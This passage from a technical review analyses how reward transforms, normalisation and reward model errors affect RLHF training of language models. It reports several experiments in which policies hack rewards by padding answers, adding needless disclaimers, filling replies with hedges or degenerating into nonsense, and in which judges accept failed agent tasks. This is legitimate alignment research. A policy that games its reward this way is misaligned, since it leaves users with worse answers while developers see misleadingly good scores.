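Both prompts contribute equal noise before the division, but afterwards the prompt with almost no real differences contributes more than three times as much as the other.

The lower bound in *RAGEN-2* gives this effect a mathematical form. Let V be the variance of the observed rewards for a prompt, σ² the variance of the repeat noise and G the number of sampled responses. The mean squared error of GRPO's update for the prompt is then at least

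(1/G) · (σ²/V) · L

where L is the average squared length of the parameter change that would make a sampled response more likely. Because V includes the noise, σ²/V can never exceed 1. The bound therefore does not grow without limit as the true differences shrink. It approaches L/G, the value for a prompt whose reward differences are pure noise, yet whose update is still scaled to full size. Without the division, σ² replaces σ²/V, so a precise judge would add little noise even if all the responses were equally good.

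Like the slope of a transform, the division leaves each prompt's signal-to-noise ratio unchanged and does harm only by giving unreliable prompts more weight. The bound covers only repeat noise, but GRPO enlarges fixed errors in the same way.

Li and colleagues tested the division by removing it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with a learned reward model, then had GPT-4o compare the trained model's responses with a baseline model's. Without the division, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts rose from 61.1% to 68.1%. Two versions that also rewarded diversity improved on AlpacaEval too, but one fell slightly on Arena-Hard, from 69.7% to 68.8%, well within the margin of error.

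On competition maths with exact binary rewards, removing the division barely changed average accuracy, which went from 23.4% to 23.5%. The noise explanation predicts this contrast, but the maths experiment also used a different base model and no KL penalty. Li and colleagues did not vary the amount of noise with everything else fixed, so the experiment does not isolate noise as the cause.

Another possible remedy is to skip prompts with little reward variance. In *RAGEN-2*, models learning a box-pushing puzzle trained on only a quarter of the prompts at each step. Their success rate was 21.1% with the highest-variance quarter and 11.0% with the lowest. But high variance can also come from noise. When *RAGEN-2* made the outcomes of moves in a navigation game more random, filtering by variance still helped at up to 50% randomness, but not at 80%. A reward model with large errors on poor responses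 could cause the same problem, because its errors would make the hardest prompts look the most informative.

### Concave functions of several average rewards

A developer with several goals can also average each reward over the policy's behaviour and then combine the averages with a concave function. For an agent that takes many actions, the developer averages the return, which is the total reward over an episode. If J₁ is the average return on helpfulness and J₂ is the average return on harmlessness, maximising log J₁ + log J₂ favours a policy that does reasonably well on both. This objective differs from summing the logarithms of the rewards for each response, because a policy can make up for a harmful response with safer ones elsewhere.

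The gradient of this objective is

(1/J₁) · gradient of J₁ + (1/J₂) · gradient of J₂

The weights 1/J₁ and 1/J₂ depend on averages that the developer has to estimate from samples. Inserting the estimates directly into the formula gives biased weights, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose the true J₂ is 0.2 and its estimates are 0.1 or 0.3 equally often. The weight is then 10 or 3.3, which averages 6.7 when the correct weight is 5. If J₁ is 0.8 and its estimates are 0.7 or 0.9 equally often, the average weight is 1.27, close to the correct 1.25. Sampling noise therefore exaggerates the emphasis on the weaker goal. With a linear combination of goals, the weights are constants, so this bias does not arise.

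Larger batches reduce the bias at a rate that depends on the function. In *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026) show that if the weights change smoothly with the averages, the bias falls in proportion to 1/B, where B is the number of sampled episodes. If the weights can have kinks, the bias is only guaranteed to fall at a rate of 1/√B. The Jensen bias of single scores differs in the same way between kinks and smooth curves.

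When the function has kinks, keeping the bias below a tolerance ε takes about 1/ε² episodes per policy update. Earlier methods therefore needed about 1/ε⁴ episodes in total to come within ε of the best policy. Ganesh and Aggarwal reduce this to about 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning. A tenfold improvement in precision then requires about 100 times as many episodes instead of 10,000.

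Their method uses multilevel Monte Carlo, a technique that gives a small random sample the same average result as a large one. Each update estimates the weights as follows:

1. Draw a random level Q, which equals 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on.
2. Sample 2^Q episodes, or only one if 2^Q would exceed a chosen maximum.
3. Compute the weights three times, from the first episode alone, from the first half of the episodes and from all of them.
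4. Subtract the half-sample weights from the full-sample weights, multiply the difference by 2^Q and add it to the single-episode weights. If 2^Q exceeded the maximum, use the single-episode weights without this correction.

The factor 2^Q cancels the probability of drawing each level, so on average the estimate equals the one-episode weights, plus the change from one episode to two, plus the change from two to four, and so on up to the maximum. The intermediate terms cancel, which leaves the average result of the largest batch. With a maximum of 1,024 episodes, the method samples only about 10 per estimate on average, because each of the ten levels uses 2^Q episodes with probability 1/2^Q.

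The method's drawback is extra variance. When Q = 5, for instance, it multiplies the difference between two noisy estimates by 32. The variance grows with the logarithm of the maximum batch size, whereas an ordinary batch of that size would have very small variance. Ganesh and Aggarwal compensate by taking small steps, so that the noise averages out over many updates while the bias stays low.

The remedy is often unnecessary. If the weights are smooth, ordinary batches of about 1/ε episodes provably achieve the same total of about 1/ε² episodes. A sum of logarithms has smooth weights as long as every average return stays safely above zero. Close to zero, the weights again become very sensitive to small errors.

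Multilevel Monte Carlo removes sampling bias but does not correct reward model error. If a reward model overrates harmful responses so that harmlessness averages 0.5 when the true average is 0.3, the estimate converges to 0.5 as batches grow. The method then gives harmlessness an average weight close to 2, although the correct weight is 3.3. If the policy learns to produce more of the overrated responses, the measured average rises further and the weight on harmlessness falls, even as the true average gets worse.

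## Measurements: where reward models are least reliable

The hypothesis assumes that scores are least reliable at the low end, where a concave transform is steepest. Researchers have tested reliability in different ways. Scoring the same response repeatedly shows how much its score varies, but misses any error that is the same each time. Comparing several reward models detects only the errors they don't share. Comparing scores with ground truth, such as whether a program passes its tests, measures the whole error, but few tasks have a ground truth. The worked examples below are original calculations unless a source is named.

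### Error by score and error by quality

A study can group responses by score and measure their true quality, or group them by true quality and measure the error in their scores. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about where a reward model is least reliable. In the earlier best-of-N example, grouping by quality shows errors three times as large for bad responses as for good ones. When the same responses are grouped by score, the low end looks very reliable, because a response that scores −2 is almost certainly bad. The high end is less reliable, since 75% of responses scoring 2 are good but only 3% of those scoring 3 are.

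Transforms act on the score, so grouping a reward model's errors by score shows what a policy gains or loses when a transform gives one range of scores more weight. Grouping them by response quality helps explain where the errors come from. Some studies do neither, including *WildReward* (2026), which finds that a reward model is more accurate when the gap between two scores is larger, but not whether its errors occur at high or low scores.

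### Code and mathematics

In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of 164 programming problems, scored them with a reward model, and plotted the share of correct answers among those with similar scores. They repeated the process ten times. The share of correct answers varied little between repetitions at low scores and at high ones (above about 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1), but varied more in the middle. They found the same pattern on two other programming benchmarks and two school-mathematics benchmarks.

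Part of this pattern arises because pass/fail results vary most when the chance of success is near one half. In a group of 20 answers, the share of correct ones has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, and 5 points if it is 95%. Even a perfectly calibrated reward model would therefore produce curves that spread in the middle. A middling score is less informative about whether an answer is correct, but that doesn't necessarily mean the reward model makes larger errors at those scores.

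The paper's examples include fixed errors at both low and high scores. On a problem about writing fractions as decimals, the reward model gave a low score to a correct program that packed several operations into one line. It gave a high score to a wrong program that mixed two valid approaches and misplaced a bracket.

Differences among the top scores also predicted correctness poorly. Zhang, Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict each group's average correctness from its scores. The line explained 89% of the variation for all answers, 95% for the best-scoring and worst-scoring answers to each problem, and only 45% for the best-scoring answers alone. A narrower range of scores lowers this figure even if the errors stay the same size, so the result does not prove that errors grow at high scores.

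They then trained policies on selected answers. Training on all answers gave a pass rate of 80.2% on the first benchmark. Training on a mix of the best-scoring answers and random others raised it to 82.9%, but using only the best-scoring answers lowered it to 75.8%, which suggests that the policy also needs poor answers to learn from. Noise does not fully explain the gain, because selection also raised accuracy on one mathematics benchmark, from 82.1% to 83.8%, when an exact answer checker replaced the reward model. However, the comparison run there did not use several answers per problem.

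### Errors among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors at high rewards matter most. In their theorem, the true rewards of the starting model's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model only rearranges these values. The KL divergence then depends on β alone, and the trained policy's average true reward is

∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · exp(u/β) du / (β · (exp(1/β) − 1))

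Here u is the score and f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of responses with that score. Because true rewards are evenly spread, the same formula gives the policy's win rate against the starting model. With β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores gets 63% of the weight and the bottom tenth gets less than 0.01%.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues plot win rate against KL divergence for reward models that rank some responses in reverse order. If the reversed responses are the best ones, the win rate looks acceptable at small divergences and then collapses. If the reward model ranks only the top 10% correctly, the win rate still approaches the best possible curve at moderate divergences. The formula gives these values for two reward models that each reverse half of the responses:

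| KL divergence (nats) | All ranked correctly | Top half reversed | Bottom half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 58% | 56% | 57% |
| 0.48 | 77% | 63% | 75% |
| 1.3 | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 3.6 | 99% | 51% | 99% |

But the weight in the formula depends on the score, and reversing the bottom half leaves every bad response with a low score. If the reward model instead swaps the worst tenth of responses with the best tenth, the win rate at β = 0.1 falls from 90% to 33%. Reversing the order within the top tenth lowers it only to 89%. Errors on bad responses are therefore almost harmless if those responses still score low, but very harmful if they get top scores.

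Zhang, Wang and colleagues also measured the accuracy of rubric-based rewards at two levels of response quality, treating GPT-4.1's preferences on 1,000 prompts as the truth. The rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on 40% to 49% of response pairs from a strong model, Qwen3-8B, and on 66% to 70% of pairs from its weaker base version. The researchers counted ties as wrong, and two good responses often meet the same criteria, so 40% is not necessarily worse than guessing. Good responses may also differ less in quality, which would make them harder to rank. Either way, the rubrics gave a policy less reliable guidance among good responses than among poor ones.

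Refining the rubrics by comparing excellent responses raised agreement by up to 9 points on the strong model's pairs and up to 4 points on the weaker model's. When a policy was trained on medical questions, the best version of the rubrics raised its win rate against Qwen3-8B from 21.7% to 34.4% and delayed overoptimization. These results fit the theorem, but accuracy improved on both sets of pairs, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of errors among good responses.

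Some reward models also give very different scores to equally good answers. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored answers to a prompt that asked for a 2019 Wimbledon winner. One reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 but gave Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, which was lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer. Only 25% of pairs of correct answers scored within 3 points of each other. Viswanathan and colleagues stress that a policy can learn to exploit such errors because they do not average out.

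This example also shows why the choice of axis matters, since the errors are on good answers but many of them occur at low scores. If Djokovic is the reference answer, Farah scores 11 points below another correct answer, Hsieh Su-wei, under both the raw reward and the log-sigmoid. The log-sigmoid's flat top doesn't reduce this gap because both answers fall on the steep part of the curve.

Reward models have difficulty judging style even when correctness is not in doubt. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on pairs of responses that differed only in style, with a stated preference for one of them. The best model chose the preferred response in 70% of pairs.

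### Disagreement between retrained reward models

Randomness in training also affects a reward model's fixed errors. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten scoring heads (small output layers) on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs. They used each head to score the preferred responses in four benchmark sets covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The median variance between the ten scores was above 3.81 in every set, which is a standard deviation of about two points. If the true rewards of two responses differed by that much, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that the better one is preferred 88% of the time.

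The heads also disagreed about the difference in score between preferred and rejected responses, so the arbitrary constant in each head's scores cannot explain all the disagreement. Some of it may still come from differences in how widely the heads spread their scores.

All ten heads used the same frozen language model, so any error from that model affected every head and did not show up as disagreement. Fully retrained models might disagree more. Even then, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that using different seeds or models does not guarantee different errors on the responses that optimization reaches. Reward models can agree on a bad response because they all overrate it.

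Banerjee and colleagues' experiment shows that retraining affects reward model scores, but not whether poor responses have noisier scores than good ones. They did not divide their results by score, and they measured the variance of individual scores only for preferred responses. The cases where reward models disagree most include good responses. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026), some models ranked short answers higher when the question needed detail, or failed to detect the quality of literary and technical writing.

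### AI judges

AI judges can be inconsistent near the top of their scale. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the competing answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. When the judges had to choose between two answers, about 14% of verdicts went against the majority verdict on the same question. Some of these reversals may reflect the order of the answers, which varied between trials.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, compared levels of quality directly. They prepared 60 travel plans of low, medium or high quality for groups of two to eight people with conflicting wishes. Three AI judges scored each plan five times unchanged, and then scored 55 versions that changed the wording or layout but kept the content. The judges ran at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. Averaged over the judges and the groups of three or more people,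 the variances on a ten-point scale were:

| Quality of plan | Variance between exact repeats | Variance between rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Medium | 0.63 | 1.15 |
| High | 0.36 | 0.99 |

The judges were most consistent about poor plans, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis assumes, though for groups of two, rewording changed the scores of poor plans more than those of the others. Zheng and colleagues suggest a floor effect, because the poor plans averaged only about 3 out of 10 and their scores had little room to fall. The floor may also hide real differences between poor plans, so a smaller variance does not mean the judge is better at ranking them.

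Taking the logarithm of the scores could reverse the result. At a score of 2.9, the poor plans' standard deviation of 0.44 becomes about 0.15. The medium plans' standard deviation is larger, at 0.79, but it falls below 0.15 if they score above about 5. A judge can therefore score bad responses more consistently on its own scale and still give them a noisier reward after a logarithm.

A judge can give perfectly repeatable scores and still be inaccurate. One of the three judges, Gemini 3 Flash, gave the same score on every exact repeat, but its variance between rewordings reached 1.72. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), lowering the temperature made a Qwen judge more consistent between repeats but increased its sensitivity to prompt wording nearly fivefold.

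Judges also differ in severity. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in benchmark results to these differences when each response gets a single score. Centring removes any constant that a judge adds to every score, however large, so a policy trained with one judge is in more danger from errors that vary with the response.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an earlier analysis, which they did not rerun, of three judges that read records of AI agents' actions on web tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of records, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long records can also involve harder tasks.

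### Failures and rare harmful responses

Some evidence supports the hypothesis that reward models make larger errors on bad responses. *OSReward* (2026) tests judges that decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. The cheaper judges are weak or too lenient, so they often accept failures as successes. On a difficult subset, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the best judge costing under $3 for the full benchmark. *OSReward* also finds that open training data contain few well-documented failures, which a reward model needs in order to learn what to reject.

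Statistical theory gives reason to expect errors where data are thin. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive confidence intervals for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features of a response. The interval is wide if the response has features that rarely differ between the compared answers. Harmful responses from a well-behaved model could easily have such features.

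Few studies directly measure reward model errors on rare harmful responses. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, a developer needs about 100,000 samples to collect 100 harmful ones. Researchers can instead write harmful examples or elicit them from a model, but a reward model may score these differently from the harmful responses that a policy would find in training. The safety set of Banerjee and colleagues gives variances for individual scores only for the preferred responses, so it does not supply the missing measurements.

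### Low, middle and high regions compared

| Region | Grouped by score | Grouped by true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Low | On code and mathematics, low scores predict correctness consistently (Zhang, Shen and colleagues) | Judges are steadier about poor travel plans (Zheng and colleagues) but accept many failed computer tasks (*OSReward*); errors on rare harmful responses are largely unmeasured |
| Middle | Correctness varies most, partly because pass/fail results always do (Zhang, Shen and colleagues) | Repeat noise is highest for medium-quality travel plans (Zheng and colleagues) |
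| High | High scores predict correctness consistently, but differences among top scores say little (Zhang, Shen and colleagues) | Rubrics rank good responses less accurately than poor ones (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) |

The clearest finding from these measurements is that reward models have trouble ranking good responses, which favours a transform that flattens at the top. The evidence on the low end is weaker and mixed, and it does not support a general rule that scores are noisiest there. Ordinary poor answers often get suitably low scores, but judges accept some bad responses, which puts them among the highest scores. Gui and colleagues found this kind of error very damaging in simulations.

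### When the policy moves

Developers usually test a reward model on the starting model's responses. In theory, if they measure its reliability separately at each reward score, the results stay valid during training, because the optimal policy keeps the same mix of responses at each score. Results grouped by response quality stop being valid, because the policy comes to favour responses that the reward model overrates.

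Even the map by score may have too little data at the scores the trained policy reaches. Suppose the starting scores are normal with standard deviation 1, and the policy trains on the raw reward with β = 0.5. The average score then rises by two points. About 16% of the trained policy's responses score more than three points above the old average, compared with only 0.13% of the starting responses. A sample of 1,000 starting responses would contain one or two that score this high.

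Real training can also change the mix of responses at each score. For example, high scores may go to thorough answers early in training and to padded ones later.

Ameur and colleagues derive the error that results when an evaluator measures a judge's error rates on one agent's output and uses them to correct its verdicts on another's. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of successes with short records and 35% of those with long ones, and rejects 90% of failures regardless of length. If 80% of the successes in the first sample have short records, the judge accepts 75% of successes overall. A later policy succeeds on 60% of tasks, but only 20% of its successes have short records. Correcting the judge's verdicts with the error rates from the first sample gives an estimated success rate of 32%. Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict does not generally help, because if the judge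 is usually wrong about a certain kind of record, the majority verdict is wrong even more often.

A more detailed map can account for such differences, but it needs many labels. Ameur and colleagues simulated a map with 48 categories of record and required at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures in each. The categories that met this requirement covered 21% of the new agent's records with 600 labels and 80% with 4,800.

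Training does not always make a map outdated. In the programming experiments of Zhang, Shen and colleagues, scores explained 89% of the variation in correctness between groups at the start of training, 91% midway and 88% at the end. But the training prompts were all programming problems, and the policy had less room to change the kind of answer it gave than it would in open-ended conversation.

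## Training experiments with transformed rewards

Four research groups have trained language models on transformed rewards and compared the results with training on the raw score. Wang and colleagues used the log-sigmoid, Maura-Rivero and colleagues a straight line joined to a logarithm, Fu and colleagues the sigmoid, and Viswanathan and colleagues a function that rises in steps. Each group reports less reward hacking with its own transform, but it is less clear that the shape of the curve caused the reduction. The two groups that tested the log-sigmoid disagree about how well it works. Calculations in this section are original unless the text names a source.

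### The log-sigmoid at equal divergence

Wang and colleagues derived the log-sigmoid from the policy they wanted to end up with, which is the starting model restricted to good responses. If p(x, y) is the probability that response y to prompt x is good, Bayes' rule gives this policy as

π(y given x) = π₀(y given x) · p(x, y) / Z(x)

The exponent 1/β on p controls how strongly the policy favours good responses. The KL-penalised optimum is proportional to π₀ exp(reward/β), so it matches this target if the reward is log p(x, y). Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that is σ(z), so the reward is log σ(z).

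With β = 1, sampling from the target policy means drawing a response from the starting model, keeping it with probability σ(z), and otherwise drawing again. The transform therefore hardly separates responses that beat the reference 99% of the time from those that beat it 99.9% of the time. The derivation treats σ(z) as the true probability that a response beats the reference, so it assumes that the reward model is right.

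The experiments used PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, and public dialogues that Anthropic had collected with human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model with 220 million parameters on half of each training set and used the other half to train the policy with PPO. For helpfulness, the reference was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the prompt, a level meant to be good but achievable. Two further models estimated this percentile by predicting the mean and spread of those scores. For harmlessness, the reference was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". The researchers trained with six or eight KL weights for each reward, running each for 20,000 steps.

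The policies were evaluated with two judges that were not used in training. One was a much larger reward model, under which a response won on helpfulness if it beat the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses, and on harmlessness if it beat the 95th. The other was a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, which compared each response with a random one from the starting model. Under both judges, the log-sigmoid policies won more often than the raw-score policies at every KL divergence. This result counts against the hypothesis, which predicts that a policy trained on a concave reward loses true reward sooner at the same divergence.

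However, measuring win rate favors the log-sigmoid. Suppose one policy scores four points above the winning threshold on half its prompts and one point below it on the rest, while another scores one point above it on every prompt. The first has the higher average, 1.5 points above the threshold, but wins only 50% of the time, while the second always wins. Training on the log-sigmoid produces the second pattern, and Wang and colleagues found fewer very high and very low scores at matched divergence. Their results held for other thresholds, but win rate does not measure how far a response clears any threshold, so the higher win rates do not establish a higher average true reward. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so its scores would not reveal errors that both learned from the labels.

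A more direct check was to group the trained policies' responses by their score from the small reward model and examine the large model's scores in each group. The log-sigmoid reduced overoptimization most among the highest-scoring responses. This fits the measurements showing that reward models are worst at ranking good responses.

The log-sigmoid policies also used two shortcuts much less often than the raw-score policies, which had learned to format helpful answers as lists and to answer risky questions by recommending a doctor, lawyer or other professional. But the researchers found the second shortcut by searching a raw-score policy's outputs for a dominant theme, and an equally thorough search of the log-sigmoid policies might have turned up different shortcuts.

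Neither part of the transform helped on its own. Centring the score without applying the nonlinear function left performance unchanged, as expected, since centring a linear reward does not change the optimal policy. Applying the nonlinear function without centring made performance worse than with the raw score. The constant in a Bradley–Terry score is arbitrary, so with a fixed reference of zero, every response to one prompt may score far below the reference, where the curve is nearly straight, while every response to another scores far above it, where the curve is flat from the start of training.

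Wang and colleagues also trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, counting a response as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both. The sum of two log-sigmoids won more often than the best weighted sum of raw scores. This held even where there was hardly any hacking to prevent, in best-of-N with up to 191 responses and in policies that had moved only a little from the starting model. The researchers attributed those gains to better balance between the goals. At larger divergences, the raw-score policies began to hack and the gap widened. These policies pushed harmlessness scores very high, then exploited the helpfulness model harder to keep its scores up.

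### The Inada transform

Maura-Rivero and colleagues took their transform from economics. The Inada conditions describe how satisfaction grows with consumption: it always rises, each extra unit adds less than the one before, the gain from another unit is infinite at zero consumption, and it shrinks to nothing as consumption grows. Their version for rewards is

g(r) = U(r − τ + 1) for r above τ

g(r) = b · (r − τ) for r at or below τ

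U(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), or log c if γ = 1

Here τ is the threshold for a satisfactory score, γ sets how quickly the curve flattens above it, and b (β in the paper) is the slope below it. The transform departs from the Inada conditions at low scores because its slope there stays at b instead of becoming infinite. The best of 24 settings was b = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0.

The researchers used Gemma 2B, a small open model, for the policy and both reward models. They trained the policy on the sum of an untransformed helpfulness score and a transformed harmlessness score, using REINFORCE with a KL weight of 0.2 and a learned estimate of the expected reward. A larger Gemma model compared its answers with those of a policy trained on the sum of the two untransformed scores. Excluding ties, the policy trained with the transformed score won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.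 Including ties, it won about 34% of the harmlessness comparisons, lost 11% and tied the rest.

The raw-sum policy had clearly learned to hack the reward. It ended an answer about hot dog toppings with a disclaimer that it was not a doctor, and it added smiley faces and "I hope this helps!" to many replies. The examples from the policy trained on transformed rewards contain no such disclaimers.

The paper also reports results for each part of the transform, and for runs that applied it to the helpfulness score instead. When γ = 0 and b = 1, the formula reduces to r − τ, so some of these runs only added a constant to the reward. The table gives win rates on the test prompts without ties.

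| Change to the reward | Harmlessness wins | Helpfulness wins |
|---|---|---|
| Slope 2 below the threshold, logarithm above (recommended) | 75% | 52% |
| Slope 1 below, logarithm above | 88% | 7% |
| Slope 2 below, slope 1 above | 65% | 60% |
| Add 3 to every helpfulness score | 75% | 52% |
| Add 5 to every helpfulness score | 47% | 57% |

Adding 3 to every score produced the same win rates as the recommended transform. A constant cannot change the optimal policy or the curvature of the reward, though it can disturb early training until the estimate of the expected reward catches up. The difference between adding 3 and adding 5 shows how much results can vary for reasons other than the shape of the reward. The paper's standard errors, about one percentage point, reflect the choice of test prompts but not this variation between training runs. Testing on separate prompts does not help either,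 because the researchers tested the same trained policy that had come out best of 24.

The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the curve itself helped. In the table, the steeper slope at low scores appears to matter more than the logarithm above them, but a single run of each variant is not enough to rely on, given the effect of adding a constant. The policy trained without the steeper slope answered so evasively that it nearly always lost on helpfulness. Removing the logarithm made the policy somewhat less harmless and more helpful.

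One pattern across the settings does agree with the hypothesis. Harmlessness win rates on the validation prompts averaged 62% over the eight settings with b = 2 but 45% over the eight with the steeper slope, b = 3, and they were lower with b = 3 in six of the eight matched pairs. A steeper penalty on harmful responses should make the policy more harmless if the reward model is accurate, so the steeper slope may have magnified errors in the harmlessness score. But a larger slope also makes the KL penalty relatively weaker and the rewards harder to predict, so errors at low scores are only one possible cause.

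### The sigmoid and the size of the reward

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 prompts. Their reward model agreed with about 70% of held-out preferences. For each prompt, they sampled ten reference responses from the starting model, applied the sigmoid to the difference between the policy's score and each reference score, and used the average as the reward. This average is the reward model's estimate of how often the policy's response beats the starting model's. A single reference worked about as well as ten.

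The table shows their results after one pass through the prompts. The win rate is against the starting model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3, and is adjusted for length. The starting model's responses averaged 899 in length on the same scale.

| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Raw score, standardised by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
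| Raw score, clipped to one standard deviation either side of its running mean | 0% | 3,096 |
| Raw score, rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Training on the raw score severely degraded the model. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it produced ornate nonsense about mosaics and "celestial gardens". The log-sigmoid transformation prevented the most severe degradation, but the policy still ended up slightly worse than the model it started from.

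The rescaled raw score, which has no curvature, came within four points of the sigmoid. At any moment in training, dividing the scores by their range preserves their relative spacing and affects the optimal policy in the same way as multiplying the KL weight by that range. If scores span 20 points, the weight of 0.005 used here acts like 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the penalty much less, and those runs failed. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the KL weight on the raw score from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score and raised the win rate. Much of the sigmoid's advantage over the raw score may therefore come from making the reward smaller relative to the penalty.

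Clipping failed to reduce hacking even though it also limits the reward, probably because its limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises with the policy's scores. A fixed ceiling on the raw score did reduce hacking.

The position of the curve also matters. A policy trained with a steep sigmoid shifted three points to the right learned slowly at first, because the function is nearly flat around the policy's starting scores, and later began to hack the reward. Like the ordinary sigmoid, this function is bounded, but it is steepest at scores well above the reference. Its failure suggests that high scores are where the reward model can harm training.

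Another sign of this in the January 2026 version of the paper is that the reward model's estimates stopped matching the judge's verdicts once the predicted chance of beating the reference exceeded 0.8, which corresponds to a score about 1.4 points above the reference's. In that version, the best checkpoint (saved copy of the model) from each run had a win rate of 70.5% with the raw score, 72.2% with the log-sigmoid and 69.4% with the sigmoid. All three rewards could produce a good policy, and they differed mainly in how long the policy stayed good as training continued. A developer who tests checkpoints against a reliable judge and stops training in time would gain little from the transform. For a developer without such a judge, the sigmoid makes the timing of that stop less important, and the point where its reward levels off is a usable signal to stop.

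In the November 2026 version of their paper, Fu and colleagues compared the sigmoid with the raw score on four base models, using another set of dialogues and GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO, the raw score led to hacking in both Gemma2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B, while the sigmoid policies stayed stable. Qwen3-4B improved steadily with either reward and did slightly better with the raw score. The new runs did not include the log-sigmoid.

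Two of the researchers also judged 200 pairs of responses. One preferred the trained policy in 70.0% of pairs and the other in 71.5%, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%. All the pairs came from a sigmoid run, so the check supports GPT-5-nano's judgments of that policy but doesn't test its comparison between rewards.

### Ignoring small differences in score

A smooth transform shrinks some differences in score but always gives a higher score a higher reward. Viswanathan and colleagues instead remove small differences. They assume that responses fall into a few classes, that responses within a class are equally good, and that their scores differ only by error. If the errors are smaller than half the distance between classes, a step function that is flat within each class restores the true ranking and removes any incentive to exploit the errors.

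In practice the classes are unknown, so the method estimates them for each prompt:

1. Score every response four times, each time switching off a random 2% of the reward model's internal units, and use the spread of the four scores as an estimate of the score's uncertainty.
2. Group the responses so that any two in a group have at least a chosen probability, for example 80%, of differing by less than a tolerance Δ.
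3. Give the lowest-scoring group the lowest whole-number reward, the next group one more, and so on.

Viswanathan and colleagues set Δ and the probability using 13 prompts that they wrote and labelled. Δ was 10 points for two of their four reward models.

The method can give two responses different rewards because their scores are noisy, which is a poor reason to separate them. With a tolerance of 10 and a probability of 80%, it groups two responses with identical scores only if the estimated standard deviation of the difference between their scores is below 7.8 points. If the worst responses have the noisiest scores, the method would preserve more of the spurious differences among them. The fixed tolerance probably accounts for most of the method's effect, since taking more than four scores did not improve performance. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes equally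 noisy scores at every level of quality, which is unlikely to hold in practice.

The experiments tested the idea by giving the reward model a known error, a preference for hedging words such as "possibly". Most of its training pairs compared a correct response with an incorrect one, but in 10% or 20% of pairs the responses were equally correct and the label favoured hedging. At 20%, a policy trained on the raw score first improved, then filled its answers with hedges and followed instructions less well. Its answer to one riddle was at first a casino, "possibly a nightclub", and later had "possibly" in almost every sentence. A policy trained on the grouped reward hedged less and continued to follow instructions. Clipping extreme scores worked well when 10% of pairs favoured hedging but failed badly at 20%.

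The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on four existing reward models and tested it on mathematics and instruction-following, where a program can check the answers. They used two KL weights and three runs for each setting. They compared the grouped reward with the raw score, counting a difference as clear if the ranges of one standard deviation around the two averages did not overlap. The grouped reward did clearly better in 10 of 24 comparisons and never clearly worse. With one reward model, it raised mathematics accuracy from 39.5% to 45.9%. With another, it raised accuracy from 20.8% to 45.1%, but the starting model already scored 47.2%, so the grouped reward only reduced the harm from training. One standard deviation is a weak test, and the 24 comparisons come from only eight pairs of settings. Some of the unclear differences favoured the raw score. With a third reward model,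 the grouped reward lowered average mathematics accuracy from 50.1% to 47.8% at the smaller KL weight and from 51.6% to 33.4% at the larger one, where one of the three runs failed.

Replacing scores with group numbers also shrinks large differences. A response that scores 100 points above the next group gets the same advantage as one that scores 11 points above it. Since these runs compared the method only with the raw score, the gain could come from limiting extreme scores as much as from ignoring small differences. Near the edge of a group, a small error can still move a response up by a full step.

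### Why the log-sigmoid results differ

Both groups that tested the log-sigmoid found it better than the raw score, but they differ on whether it is good enough. It performed best at every divergence in Wang and colleagues' experiments, while in Fu and colleagues' experiments the policy was still hacking the reward after one pass through the data. Several details of the experimental designs could explain the difference.

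| | Wang and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | PaLM-2-XXS | Gemma2-2B |
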